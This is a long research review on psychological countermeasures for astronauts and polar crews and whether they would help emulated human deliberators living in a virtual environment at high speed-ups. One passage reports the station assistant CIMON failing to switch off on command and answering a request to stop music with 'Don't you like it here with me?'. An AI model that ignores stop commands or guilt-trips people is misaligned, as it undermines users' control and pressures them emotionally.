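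Christiano suggested that a deliberator's community might include other emulations of the same person. Such a group would begin with no faultlines. Nobody has studied a crew like it, and the research on similar values gives only limited reason for optimism. People with the same temperament and blind spots might understand one another perfectly but still be poor at noticing one another's mistakes.

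### Training together

NASA teaches new astronauts to manage conflict and stress and to work with people from other cultures. It added the cross-cultural course after astronauts who had flown on Mir and the International Space Station asked for more preparation. New astronauts also practise leadership and teamwork on wilderness expeditions, where a quarrel has real consequences but the group can go home soon.

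Training teams generally improves their performance. Landon cites a meta-analysis in which debriefings, where a team discusses what went well and badly, improved performance by 20 to 25 per cent. A debriefing method tested on NASA's flight controllers improved their teamwork and technical skills and helped them qualify sooner. But without a refresher, the gains from team training may fade after 6 to 12 months, before a long mission ends. A deliberating group would therefore need to practise repeatedly.

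Crews in simulated missions and at polar stations often get much less preparation. *Living on the edge* describes their training as underdeveloped or absent, except for a few years when the European Space Agency trained crews for Concordia in communication, leadership, conflict management and related skills. Comparing those years with others might show whether the training helped, although the crews would have differed in other ways too.

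There is good reason for crews to train together before departure. Research cited in *Living on the edge* suggests that crews have more energy for building cohesion in the first half of a mission, and that bad relations formed early tend to last. Crew members who train together can settle some disagreements while they still have other people around, and the agency can replace someone who clearly does not fit. None of this research directly compares crews that trained together with crews that met on arrival. HERA could make that comparison by giving a random half of its four-person crews several weeks of joint training and teaching members of the other crews the same skills separately.

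## Does psychological support work at a distance?

Even carefully chosen crew members can become distressed. On the International Space Station they can talk live with a psychologist on the ground, but a crew on its way to Mars could not. NASA has therefore supported research on self-guided therapy programs and on tools that try to detect distress from faces, voices and language. The programs have helped people on Earth who were moderately depressed or under stress at work, but research in confined crews has mostly shown whether people like the programs.

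### Fifteen minutes every two weeks

A NASA astronaut on the station normally has a private conversation with a psychologist or psychiatrist every two weeks, for at least 15 minutes. At that minimum, the conversations total a little over three hours in a six-month stay. Dev and colleagues explain that the clinician uses them to assess the astronaut, and the astronaut can use them to complain in confidence. The clinician can also provide treatment during these calls if the astronaut needs it.

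A flight surgeon also calls every week. These calls are mainly about physical health, but a doctor who knows a patient well may also notice their mood. On the Soviet station Salyut 7, the cosmonaut Valentin Lebedev was once irritated and trying to hide it. His doctor noticed and asked him to wait a moment. Lebedev then heard a familiar Ukrainian melody, realised that his son was playing it on the piano, and wept. The doctor could respond so quickly only because the two were talking live.

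Astronauts' psychiatric interviews begin a year before launch and continue until 30 days after the return. They cover sleep, workload, family and relations with crewmates. Before the flight, astronauts also take classes on the psychological effects of long flights, and crew medical officers learn to treat serious psychiatric symptoms. The station carries two drugs each for anxiety, depression and psychosis, as well as sedatives and a restraint system. After landing, NASA's psychologists help astronauts readjust to work and family life, building on the trust they have already established.

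Once a month, astronauts also take a computer test called WinSCAT, which lasts 11 to 15 minutes. It measures attention and memory but not judgement or decision-making, and it may be too easy to reveal a small decline in someone as able as an astronaut. Researchers on the station are studying a longer set of ten tests, called Cognition, that includes reasoning and decision-making. Cognition would be more relevant for a simulated deliberator.

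### What a clean record can show

Astronauts praise this support when they return. Some tell NASA's clinicians that they did not realise how important "that psych stuff" was until they reached the station. Dev and colleagues also point to the absence of behavioural emergencies, which they call "indirect evidence" that the current measures work on missions of about six months to a year.

The evidence is indirect because no comparable group of astronauts went without the support. Selection, interesting work, calls home and the option of an early return might have prevented emergencies by themselves. The record would look the same whether the private conversations contributed a lot or very little.

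Emergencies are also so rare that a record without any doesn't rule out a real risk. If the risk were 1 per cent per six-month stay in orbit, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that 300 people could each complete a stay without an emergency. A space agency might accept a 1 per cent risk per stay. But a deliberator who faced it every six months for a hundred years would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one emergency, assuming the risk stayed constant.

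Lesser problems are more common. Logan Smith (2024), in *Automated Psychotherapy in a Spaceflight Environment*, cites 34 reported behavioural problems among 208 people on 89 Space Shuttle missions, which typically lasted only about two weeks. Many such problems pass quickly and endanger no one. Smith also notes that the true number is widely believed to be higher, because some astronauts do not tell the ground about their difficulties.

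### Therapy without a therapist

Communication delay would disrupt therapy on the way to Mars. A therapist who heard a patient hesitate could not ask why until the patient had moved on to something else. Training a crewmate as a therapist would avoid the delay, but Smith points out that patient and therapist would then also be colleagues who could not get away from each other. A patient might have to confide in someone they were quarrelling with.

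A self-guided program avoids both problems. It typically explains a technique, sets exercises and tracks the user's symptoms with questionnaires. Most draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to recognise and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour.

One program for astronauts, the Virtual Space Station, includes modules on conflict, stress and depression. A crew of six tried it during eight months at HI-SEAS. They rated the conflict and stress modules highly and found others less acceptable. The lower ratings do not necessarily mean those modules were poor, since people who are not depressed have little use for depression treatment. The crew also wanted to learn how to use the modules to help one another, which a program for solitary use does not teach.

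*Randomized Controlled Trial of a Computerized Interactive Media-Based Problem Solving Treatment* (Sandoval, Buckey and colleagues, 2017) tested the depression module on people outside confinement. Problem-solving treatment teaches people to define a difficulty, think of possible solutions, try one and review the result. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the program or to no treatment. Dev and colleagues report that symptoms in the treated group fell from moderate to mild after three weekly sessions.

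Some of that improvement could have come from the attention and the expectation of getting better, which the untreated group did not have. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the program helps than that problem-solving is why. For a crew with no other help, no treatment is still the relevant comparison. A designer of virtual environments would care more about why the program works, because a treatment that works mainly by raising hopes might wear off with repeated use.

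Another trial, led by Raphael Rose, compared a self-guided course called This Way Up with live remote therapy modelled on the space station's private conversations. UCLA describes what appears to be the same trial, which recruited medical and dental students, graduate students in science and engineering, and health-service employees, all with symptoms of anxiety, depression or stress. They received six weekly sessions, either from a web program or from a therapist by video. According to Dev and colleagues, the results suggest the course worked as well as sessions with a psychologist.

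A program that worked as well as a therapist would be excellent news for a Mars crew, but equal effectiveness is hard to show. If the two really were equally effective, researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out that the program was worse by 0.3 standard deviations. Dev and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference. The comparison also had no untreated group, and people who seek help at a low point often feel better six weeks later even without treatment.

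A psychologist on Earth might still help someone who is following a course alone. Stony Brook University's *Asynchronous Techniques for the Delivery of Empirically Supported Psychotherapies*, a completed trial, tested ways to provide mental health support when live communication is impossible. Two versions of an online treatment included support from a therapist, and the investigators expected these to have an advantage. If occasional messages from a person add something that a program cannot, a deliberator running as a high-speed emulation would largely lose that benefit.

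### Preventing stress, and finishing the course

SMART-OP, short for "stress management and resilience training for optimal performance", is meant for people who are not ill. UCLA's *NASA Johnson Space Center Study* describes the program's exercises in monitoring stress, regulating emotions, relaxing, thinking flexibly and acting effectively on problems. Dev and colleagues report that in randomised trials SMART-OP reduced healthy people's stress and increased their sense of control over it, and reduced stress among NASA flight controllers after stressful events. Like astronauts, flight controllers have a demanding job in which mistakes can be serious. But they go home after a shift, and the program may have worked partly because they could recover there.

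As with team training, the gains may fade. Reviews of military resilience programmes generally find immediate benefits but mixed longer-term results. Some newer evidence suggests that teaching people to reflect on how they cope has more lasting effects than teaching separate skills. HI-SEAS crews who used a similar self-guided programme, Expedition-APPP, told Lyons and colleagues that it gave them a shared language for working through difficulties. They also wanted easy access to refresher training.

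People can also practise mindfulness alone, training themselves to pay sustained attention to present experience. Dev and colleagues describe a review of 29 studies with more than 2,600 healthy adults, which found that mindfulness training greatly reduced stress and moderately reduced anxiety and depression. Critics question the methods behind such findings. In Antarctica, winterers who were naturally more mindful at the start reported less stress over time, but this does not show that training would have helped the others.

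These programs can't help people who stop using them. Smith cites a meta-analysis in which 84.7 per cent of people completed cognitive behavioural therapy face to face, compared with 65.1 per cent online. Astronauts may be more likely to finish because agencies choose persistent, organised people, though Smith acknowledges that researchers haven't tested this. Low mood also makes it harder to start a session, so the people who most need the program may be the least likely to use it.

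Self-guided treatment is unsuitable for some serious conditions, such as delirium and psychosis, because patients may be unable to judge their own state or follow instructions. Smith suggests that another crew member could help deliver the treatment in these cases, alongside medication. This would bring back the awkward double role that the software was meant to avoid, but the awkwardness would matter less in an emergency.

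### Detecting distress

A crew that treats itself needs to know when treatment is necessary. Questionnaires take time and people do not always answer them truthfully, so NASA wants tools that need no effort from the crew.

The best-documented tool uses a camera to track eyelid movements and facial expressions and estimate fatigue, stress and emotion. Its developers reported in 2007 that it was accurate 68 per cent of the time. They also tried it during the 105-day and 520-day missions in Moscow, but according to Dev and colleagues, the results have not yet shown that it is reliable.

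An accuracy of 68 per cent would not be good enough for routine monitoring. Suppose the system was equally accurate for distressed and undistressed people, and a crew member was distressed at 5 out of every 100 checks. Over those 100 checks, the system would raise about 34 alarms, of which only three or four would be correct. A system that never raised an alarm would be right 95 per cent of the time but would miss every case of distress. Developers therefore need to report how many distressed people a system misses and how many false alarms it raises, as well as its overall accuracy.

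Another system, STRESSnet, analysed the language of crews in HERA and in NASA's undersea habitat. It could distinguish high-workload days from low-workload days, but this does not show that it could detect emotion. The researchers could not test that properly because the crews' own reports of their feelings hardly varied. Other teams have searched recorded speech for signs of positive and negative feeling, though Dev and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this work.

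Those unvarying reports illustrate a problem for every such tool. Researchers usually test whether a camera or microphone detects distress by comparing its results with what crew members say they feel. If crew members say they are fine when they are not, a tool that correctly detects their distress will appear to be wrong. Worse, developers who train a tool on these answers may make it miss the people who hide their feelings best.

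Interpreting people is difficult even when they are honest. In *Off-World Mental Health*, Nathan Smith, Peters and colleagues (2023) warn that a system may take a cheerful remark as proof that someone is happy, or misread people from cultures poorly represented in its training data. People use context to avoid such mistakes. A crewmate might know, for example, that somebody always makes a particular joke after bad news from home.

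### Why crews hide it

Astronauts may also avoid counselling before a mission for fear of losing a flight, according to Dev and colleagues, who add that commercial and military pilots appear to under-report symptoms too. The private conversations in orbit do not entirely remove the conflict, because the psychologist who listens to an astronaut's complaints is also there to assess the astronaut.

Software could make people more candid in some ways. A crew member can type answers without being overheard, which matters in a small spacecraft, and does not have to watch a colleague's reaction. But Logan Smith warns that crew members may still fear the program will store their answers in a personnel file or pass them to mission planners. Automatic monitoring could worsen this fear. Someone who can no longer choose what to reveal may avoid the camera, speak less or act cheerful all day.

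Nathan Smith and his colleagues are exploring a private tool that helps people monitor and manage their own well-being. Privacy removes much of the reason to lie, but it also means that nobody else may learn of a serious problem in time. An agency could compromise by keeping everything private except signs of immediate danger, and by promising in advance that a request for help would not affect future assignments. People would have to believe that promise, which may require agencies to keep it for years.

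Operators of a simulated deliberation would face a more extreme version of the same conflict. If they responded to distress by pausing an emulation or restarting it from an earlier saved state, the emulation would have a strong reason to seem content. The operators might then conclude that the environment suited it and leave its surroundings unchanged for decades.

### AI companions and counsellors

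A conversational AI on board could reply at once and adapt to what a person says, which a fixed course cannot do. Gushin and colleagues propose voice assistants that would present the news, play games and listen sympathetically when a delay rules out conversation with Earth. The company Ejenta has received funding to develop a conversational AI that could support crews emotionally. NASA also wants to evaluate autonomous therapy modules and monitoring systems from outside developers, according to yet2's *NASA Seeking*, an undated call for technology.

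Evidence on how such systems affect crews has accumulated much more slowly. Sharp and colleagues searched until April 2024 and found no eligible study of AI.

The space station has hosted a floating AI assistant called CIMON, but its main job was to help with work tasks. It failed to switch off on command, and when an astronaut asked it to stop playing music, it replied, "Don't you like it here with me?" Conversational AI has improved greatly since then, so CIMON's failures are a poor guide to what a current system could do.

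Even an AI counsellor that conversed well could give advice about a problem the person did not have if its monitoring was inaccurate. It might also encourage someone to cope alone when they ought to talk to a crewmate. Smith and colleagues are particularly concerned about assistants that pressure people or make them feel guilty. They cite simulated Mars missions in which crew members were less stressed, more cooperative and less defiant when they felt capable, connected to others and in control of what they did. This association is a good reason to let people switch an assistant off, though it does not prove that a tactful assistant would produce the same benefits.

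## Which countermeasures would carry over to emulated deliberators?

Whether a countermeasure would help an emulation depends on why it helps people. A bigger cabin relieves cramped conditions, which a virtual environment need not have. Exercise works partly through blood and hormones, so its value to an emulation would depend on whether the emulation included them. Control over one's work, tasks that seem worth doing and trusted company help through what people believe and how others treat them, so these countermeasures should carry over best.

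All of this is prediction, and it assumes an emulation faithful enough to share the original person's reactions to boredom, kindness and bad news.

### Shortages that software removes

Spacecraft are cramped because launching extra volume is expensive. According to Dev and colleagues, an expert panel concluded that each member of a Mars crew would need at least 25 cubic metres of usable space. The Orion capsule has about 9 cubic metres in total. The International Space Station has nearly 390, but it is so cluttered that one astronaut recorded a "big victory" after finding equipment the size of a domestic water heater that had been missing for over a year.

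A virtual habitat could have as many rooms and as much storage space as its occupants wanted. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates that convincing surroundings for all the senses would require several hundred trillion calculations per second, a minuscule fraction of its estimate for the emulated brain. There would therefore be little reason to simplify the surroundings to save computing power.

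Trials of remedies for such shortages are mainly useful to a designer as warnings about what not to leave out. The study in which crews ate food bars is a reason to vary the food, and the headset trials are a reason to include some countryside. A deliberator who lived beside a forest would not need 15-minute sessions in a virtual one.

But the surroundings would have to be good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate environment, which gives an emulation enough input to act and lets researchers assess it, from a convincing one, which its occupant could hardly tell from reality. They thought the game engines of 2008 could probably provide an adequate environment, but expected people to find it confining or short of stimulation. They suggested that a convincing one might be necessary if long-term mental well-being was at stake, as it would be in a deliberation lasting decades.

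A convincing world need not be accurate in every detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people accepted a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they were not paying direct attention to it, and a 3 per cent change when they were. Food may be harder to simulate convincingly than landscape, because a meal combines taste, smell and texture, and may require an especially detailed physical model of whatever is in the mouth.

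Novelty and privacy could still be scarce in a virtual environment. Someone or something would have to invent new places, or a deliberator might lose interest in the old ones, as people at Alert did with their headsets. A virtual door would keep colleagues out, but the operators could see through it unless they had bound themselves not to look.

### Remedies that need a body

An emulated brain needs sensory input and a body to control. In the fully virtual system that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, a body simulator turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, while a separate program simulates the surroundings. They consider embodiment and communication important for long-term function, and cite a 1966 study by Zubek and Macneill to support the claim that sensory or motor deprivation causes intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. At a speed-up of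 1,000, three subjective days pass in just over four minutes, so a fault that cut off a deliberator's senses could cause such deficits during an operator's brief absence.

The benefit of exercise would depend heavily on the body simulator. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a fairly simple model of blood oxygen might provide the right feedback between exertion and the brain. A deliberator with such a body could run until it was out of breath. But *Chronic, acute and protocol-dependent effects of exercise on psycho-physiological health* (Abeln, Fomina and colleagues, 2022) reviews other ways that exercise affects the brain. Exercise can raise levels of several growth factors, proteins that appear to support memory and the formation of new brain cells. It may also help regulate cortisol, a stress hormone that passes from the blood into the brain and can impair learning and memory at high levels.

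A body simulator that tracked only muscles and oxygen would leave all this out. A deliberator could run for an hour every day, feel tired and get only part of the benefit. The designer could instead supply the brain with the chemical signals of a fit, rested body, whatever the deliberator did. This would reduce the need for exercise, but nobody knows the right levels, and a mistake could alter the deliberator's mood or memory for decades.

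Some of the benefit of exercise may not depend on body chemistry. *Exercise in Isolation* (Abeln, MacDonald-Nethercott et al., 2015) lists distraction and a sense of competence among the possible reasons why exercise improves mood. Both should carry over to any body that its owner could learn to use well. Exercise would therefore be worth offering to deliberators even with a crude body simulator, but it would be unwise to rely on exercise to keep them well.

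The bodily part of a remedy can be hard to separate from the rest, as an early treatment for polar depression shows. In 1898 the ship *Belgica* became trapped in Antarctic ice, and its crew grew melancholy over the winter. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history* describes what Frederick Cook prescribed. Some of the men sat in front of a stove for several hours a day, which became known as the "baking treatment", and the crew took daily walks around the ship, which they called the "mad-house promenade". Heat, light, rest or the feeling that somebody was looking after them may have helped the men by the stove, so a designer who copied only the warmth might leave out the part that mattered.

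Light and sleep would probably still matter to an emulation with a crude body, because much of what they act on is in the brain. A faithful emulation would inherit the body clock, so it would need a believable day and night, and presumably sleep too. A designer could spare it the noise, heat and sudden shift changes that keep astronauts awake, and would then have less use for remedies tested on tired crews.

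Freedom from illness is a clearer advantage. Dev and colleagues describe a review of 100 medical conditions recorded in spaceflight. Counting the effects of pain, 94 of them could impair thinking, and 42 involved symptoms such as anxiety or irritability. Many of the medicines on the space station can also make people less alert. A virtual environment could omit these conditions and their treatments. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that even the ability to feel pain from simulated inflammation may be unnecessary.

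Researchers disagree about whether an emulation would need a copy of its original body, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe both positions. Some argue that a faithful emulation may need a close copy, because a person's reflexes and skills fit particular limbs, and hormones and metabolism continually influence temperament and drives. Others argue that a generic body should be enough if the brain can adapt to it, because people can lose limbs, replace organs or receive artificial hearing without losing their memories or identity.

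The second argument may be right about identity and still be a poor guide for designing countermeasures. In that argument, moods and hormonal changes are passing states that do not define a person, but countermeasures exist largely to influence such states. A deliberator in a generic body might be the same person, with the same memories, but cope with confinement better or worse than the original would have.

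Adapting to a new body could be an ordeal. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that if technicians scanned only the brain and attached a standard spinal cord, the emulation might spend subjective months learning to move and be essentially paralysed in the meantime. At a speed-up of 1,000, three subjective months would take about two hours in the outside world. Operators would do better to run a new emulation at normal speed until it was comfortable in its body.

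### Company, purpose and control

Giving deliberators control over their work and the company of colleagues should carry over if an emulated brain responds to freedom and friendship as the original did. A choice made in a virtual environment is still a real choice. If a deliberator decides what to work on next and the operators respect the decision, it has the same kind of control as an astronaut who plans her own day. Likewise, an emulated colleague who listens to a complaint has really listened. A virtual forest depends on the further assumption that it affects people as a real one does.

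These countermeasures would have to be genuine, though. Operators could easily offer a choice between plans they had already made equivalent, or fill the world with admirers. Astronauts find false praise annoying. A deliberator who discovered such a trick would have good reason to distrust everything else in a world the same people built. Purpose depends on honesty too, because deliberators would need grounds for believing that somebody would use their answer.

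Some measures that seem to serve the body also meet social needs. Shared meals help keep crews close, so an emulation that never needed food might still miss eating with others. Space station crews also hold birthday parties and celebrate their hundredth day. Dev and colleagues report that these celebrations lift morale and mark the passage of time. Deliberators with no end date would need their own occasions to celebrate, such as finishing one part of a long argument.

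Selection and training should carry over at first, because a faithful emulation would have the original person's temperament and skills. Self-guided therapy should too, since it consists mainly of reading, reflection and practice. The effects of any of these might not last for decades.

| Countermeasure | Human evidence | How it helps | Likely value to a deliberator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and private rooms | Weak; mostly expert opinion and crew reports | Relieves crowding | Easy to build in; privacy also depends on the operators |
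| Virtual nature | Fair for mood straight afterwards; weak for lasting benefit | Provides scenery and a break | Better as part of the world than as a treatment |
| Varied food | Fair, but crews on a dull menu also ate too little | Relieves monotony | High if taste and smell are convincing |
| Changing light | Fair; few crews, all short of sleep | Sets the body clock | Necessary if the emulation includes the clock |
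| Exercise | Good outside confinement; weak inside | Body chemistry, distraction, sense of competence | Uncertain; depends on the simulated body |
| Control over one's schedule | Weak; one crew, whose messages became delayed at the same time | Freedom to change what is not working | High if operators respect it |
| Meaningful work | Weak; ratings and interviews | Gives effort a purpose | High if the purpose is genuine |
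| Trusted company | Fair, but observational | Support and conversation | High among emulations running at the same speed |
| Selection | Weak, beyond screening out serious illness | Favours people who cope well | Good at first; unknown over decades |
| Team training | Good for teams in general; little from long confinement | Teaches people to handle conflict | Good with regular practice |
| Self-guided therapy | Fair outside confinement; crews have mainly rated its acceptability | Teaches ways of coping | Good, and needs no outside therapist |
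| Contact with home | Weak; few experiments with family calls | Support from people outside the crew | Low at high speed without special arrangements |

The evidence is weakest for some of the measures most likely to carry over, partly because they are hard to test. Researchers cannot randomly assign friendships, for example, the way they can assign different lamps to different crews. Weak evidence of this kind does not mean the benefits are small.

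The evidence may be enough to justify letting deliberators set their own timetable and telling them the truth about their work, since both would take little effort and be easy to reverse. Altering an emulation's hormones to replace exercise could do lasting harm, so a designer should want much stronger evidence before trying it.

### Calling home at a thousand times normal speed

Speed would affect contact with home more than any other measure. At a speed-up of 1,000, one second outside is 16.7 subjective minutes. If a relative hesitated for a second before answering, the deliberator's wait would be close to the longest one-way delay between Earth and Mars, about 22 minutes. Software could record the answer and play it back at a natural pace, but recording a one-minute answer would still take nearly 17 subjective hours. If the relative slept for eight hours before replying, the deliberator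 would wait about 11 months.

If the family called every week, the deliberator would experience 19 years between calls and receive about five in a subjective century. Even daily calls would be 2.7 subjective years apart.

The operators could slow the emulation to normal speed for each call. Suppose it otherwise runs 1,000 times faster and has a one-hour call every subjective week. The other 167 hours of its week take about ten minutes of outside time, and the call takes a full hour, so calls fill about 86 per cent of outside time. The whole week takes 1.167 hours, which reduces the effective speed-up to 168 / 1.167, or about 144.

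If an emulation runs *S* times faster than normal between calls and spends *c* of every *T* subjective hours on calls at normal speed, its effective speed-up is *T* / (*c* + (*T* − *c*)/*S*). As *S* increases, this approaches *T*/*c*. With one hour of calls per subjective week, the effective speed-up stays below 168, however fast the computer is.

| One-hour call at normal speed | Effective speed-up | Outside time for 100 subjective years |
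|---|---|---|
| Every subjective day | 23 | 4.3 years |
| Every subjective week | 144 | 8 months |
| Every subjective month | 422 | 12 weeks |
| Every subjective year | 898 | 6 weeks |
| Never | 1,000 | 5 weeks |

A short talk with an outside psychologist would slow the deliberators less. Fifteen minutes every two subjective weeks, the present minimum on the space station, would leave an effective speed-up of about 570. But the psychologist would have to be ready again 20 minutes after each conversation ended, day and night.

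Weekly family calls would be even harder on the people at home. A relative would talk for an hour, rest for ten minutes and then talk for another hour, for eight months. Several relatives could take turns, but they would soon run out of news. The deliberator would have a week's news for each call, while the relatives would have only ten minutes' worth. The calls might still be comforting, but they would no longer be a way to keep up with life at home.

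Running the emulation more slowly all the time would restore some of the balance. At normal speed, family contact could work as it does on the space station, but a hundred years of deliberation would take a hundred years. A speed-up of 10 would cut that to ten years, and weekly calls would come every ten subjective weeks. The operators would still have to slow the emulation for each call, but an hour a week outside would delay the deliberation very little.

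Running an emulation more slowly would make sense if nobody needed the answer soon, and might be unavoidable. Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations will probably run more slowly than biological brains if computing power is the bottleneck. An emulation running at a tenth of normal speed would keep its relatives waiting. In Christiano's version of the idea, an AI might predict the deliberation without running it. The relatives could not then take part, so the AI would also have to predict what they would say.

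Letters would let the emulation keep its full speed. If a relative spent half an hour reading a letter and writing a reply, the deliberator would wait three subjective weeks, which people can tolerate. But nobody could keep replying at that rate, and one letter a day from outside would amount to only 37 in a subjective century.

Relatives could write many of the letters beforehand. Someone who wrote one every day for a year would give the deliberator enough to open one about every hundred days throughout the century. Such letters would go out of date for a Mars crew, but much less so for a fast emulation, because after fifty subjective years only 18 days would have passed at home and a child who was five at the start would still be five. However, letters written in advance could not respond to anything that had happened to the deliberator.

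Emulating the family as well would make ordinary conversation possible. However, the relatives would then be confined too, and a young child could not consent to that. Like crewmates, they would know no more than the deliberator about events at home, and it could no longer turn to them as people outside the strain. The original relatives would also remain outside, so a deliberator living with a copy of its wife could still miss the original.

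Even company inside the virtual environment would depend on how far apart the computers were. At a speed-up of 1,000, light travels only 300 kilometres in a subjective second. Two emulations on computers that far apart would hear each other at least a subjective second late, which is enough to make conversation awkward. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that computers jointly running one brain in real time should be within 300 kilometres of each other, to avoid delays longer than the brain's own. For a brain running a thousand times faster, the limit would be 300 metres.

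The best arrangement at high speed is probably good company inside the environment, a large stock of letters, and a family call every subjective month or year. At 422 times normal speed, a deliberator with monthly calls would still complete a subjective century in 12 weeks of real time. If it needed much more contact with home than that, the operators should slow it down.

### Good moods and good judgement

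The most serious objection to using crew research at all is that a countermeasure could carry over perfectly to emulated deliberators without improving their deliberation. Crew studies mostly measure mood, sleep, teamwork and performance on set tasks, over weeks or months. The deliberators would have to judge what humanity should value, perhaps over a century, and nobody has the correct answers to check their judgments against.

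In the Antarctic study of exercise by Abeln and colleagues, the more active men kept steadier moods but did not do significantly better on three short computer games that involved matching symbols, comparing sums and remembering patterns of tiles. The study had only eight men, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on thinking. But it does not support the idea that a measure which steadies people's mood also makes them think better, and the games tested skills very different from moral judgement.

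Other research on exercise in isolation does little to close the gap. *Exercise and physiological monitoring in isolated, confined and extreme environments* (Lima, Dinis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies. Seven of them had people lie in bed for weeks to imitate weightlessness, and the review lists cognition as an outcome in only two.

The longest of those studies took place during Mars-500. A benefit that shrank by 10 per cent a year would have shrunk by about 14 per cent by the end of that mission, far too little for a study of six people to detect. After ten years only about a third of the benefit would remain, and after fifty almost none. Crew research therefore cannot distinguish a permanent benefit from one that would disappear early in a long deliberation.

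Part of the case for countermeasures still holds despite this objection. Whatever good judgement requires, people are unlikely to show much of it when they are severely depressed, cannot concentrate, refuse to speak to one another or are no longer willing to do the work. Evidence about what makes crews miserable or quarrelsome can therefore help a designer avoid conditions in which deliberation would probably fail.

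The evidence cannot show which of two tolerable environments would produce the wiser answer. If deliberators scored 35 out of 50 for positive affect in one and 38 in the other, the higher score would be no reason to trust the second group's conclusions more.

Crew studies measure roughly what a designer would need to know for the separate aim of sparing emulations from suffering. With only this aim, the designer might give a quarrelsome group more agreeable companions. But if the designer also cared about the group's answer, they would need to know whether the quarrels had been exposing mistakes, which crew studies have not measured.

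## What could an unlimited virtual environment add?

A virtual environment could offer deliberators things that no polar station or spacecraft has, such as any landscape they liked, thousands of neighbours, and a way to start every morning rested without sleeping. Most of these ideas come from writers on the economics and ethics of emulation. The best known is the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) predicts that emulations, or "ems", will do nearly all the work. The ideas address real problems of isolated crews, but several depend on making copies of people and later ending them.

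### Anywhere to live

Crews tire of the same few rooms. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that emulations could experience whatever world they wanted. They could try other bodies or visit outer space. Nobody could hurt them physically if the software blocked the sensation of a punch.

The main drawback of an unlimited virtual environment is the power it gives to whoever runs the software. Karnofsky warns that a person who controlled an emulation's environment could have almost unlimited power over the emulation, and he thinks such a world would need enforceable rights. A designer could reduce the danger by letting deliberators alter their own rooms and vote on changes to shared places, although the operators would still control the computer.

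People may also choose surroundings in which they work less well. *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people preferred virtual natural settings but were more productive in a virtual office. Novelty can also be distracting. In *Just a Normal Day in the Metaverse* (2022), some people working in a virtual environment felt overwhelmed by how new it was and how much they could do there. This feeling should fade with practice, but a world that kept changing to prevent monotony might keep distracting people. A plain room for work and a varied choice of places to visit afterwards would probably suit a deliberator better than a new landscape every morning.

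### Long stays in headsets

Researchers have not studied anyone who lived in a virtual world for months. The longest continuous stay that Biener and colleagues describe, apart from anecdotes, is one man's 24-hour experiment on himself. In their own study, 16 university employees and researchers did their normal work for five eight-hour days in a headset and another five at a physical desk, with half starting in the headset. Biener and colleagues kept the two setups as similar as possible, so the headset offered few of virtual reality's potential advantages.

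People rated their workload at 46 out of 100 in the headset and 34 at the desk. On seven-point scales, they rated their productivity at 4.1 in the headset and 4.9 at the desk, and their well-being at 4.3 and 5.3. Negative affect was slightly higher in the headset, while positive affect did not differ significantly. Simulator sickness scores were almost four times as high in the headset. Two other people dropped out on their first day in the headset because of migraine, nausea or anxiety.

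These results would be discouraging if they came from the virtual world itself, but most of the complaints were about the equipment.

| Complaint | Likely cause | Would an emulation share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, pressure on the face, dry eyes | The headset | No |
| Sickness | Eyes and inner ears disagree | Not if its simulated senses agree |
| Blurred text, a vanishing keyboard | Low resolution and poor tracking | Only in a crude simulation |
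| Unease about unseen people nearby | The user's body is in another room | No, but it might worry about operators watching |
| Missing chats with colleagues | Working alone | Yes, unless it had company |
| Distraction by novelty | A new world with many options | Yes, at least at first |

Nine of the 16 liked that the isolation of the headset let them concentrate, although three found it a bit scary not to see who was around them.

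People adapt to some of the discomfort. Eye strain in the headset fell significantly faster over the week than eye strain at the desk. In *Just Roll with It* (2025), each extra minute in virtual reality raised the odds of a higher sickness score by 11 per cent, which nearly triples the odds over ten minutes. Repeated exposure reduced the odds by 75 per cent.

In *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild*, Biener, Winston and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had regularly used Apple's Vision Pro headset for at least six months. Four wore it every day for five hours or more. Eight thought it made them more productive, and nine did not feel isolated. But the researchers recruited participants from online groups for enthusiasts, and people who disliked the headset had presumably stopped using it. The interviews therefore show only that some people tolerate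 long use well.

According to *Usage Matters* (2026), researchers still know little about the effects of sessions that last for hours or continue over weeks. Even the most enthusiastic Vision Pro users could take the headset off and go for a walk, so their experience is weak evidence about people for whom the virtual world is the only one.

### Does it matter that the mountain is simulated?

A deliberator would presumably know that its surroundings were simulated, and knowing this might spoil them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought people had good reasons to refuse it, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people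 have made.

The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *Reality+* (2022) that a virtual world need not be like Nozick's machine, which plays prearranged experiences to someone who takes them for real. People in a virtual world can know that it is virtual, make their own choices and meet other real people. Chalmers also argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, so someone who sees a virtual tree is not under an illusion.

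This is a good reply to Nozick's first two reasons. A deliberator who worked out an argument in a virtual library would really have worked it out, and one who was patient with an annoying neighbour would really be patient. The third reason is harder to dismiss. Chalmers accepts that virtual worlds are artificial, but notes that cities are largely artificial too and people live good lives in them. City dwellers can visit the countryside, though. Even a live view of the sea would give a fast emulation little relief, since at a speed-up of 1,000, waves arriving ten seconds apart would seem to arrive nearly three hours apart.

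Knowing that a scene is unreal can change how people react to it. In *What's in a BIP?* (2026), some people who had to cross a virtual plank steadied themselves by remembering that it was not real. One reasoned that there must be a floor because this was an experiment. If that thought can weaken fear, it might also weaken the pleasure of a view. But these people could feel the real floor, and some described sensing both worlds at once. An emulation would have only one set of sensations, so it might think about the difference less often.

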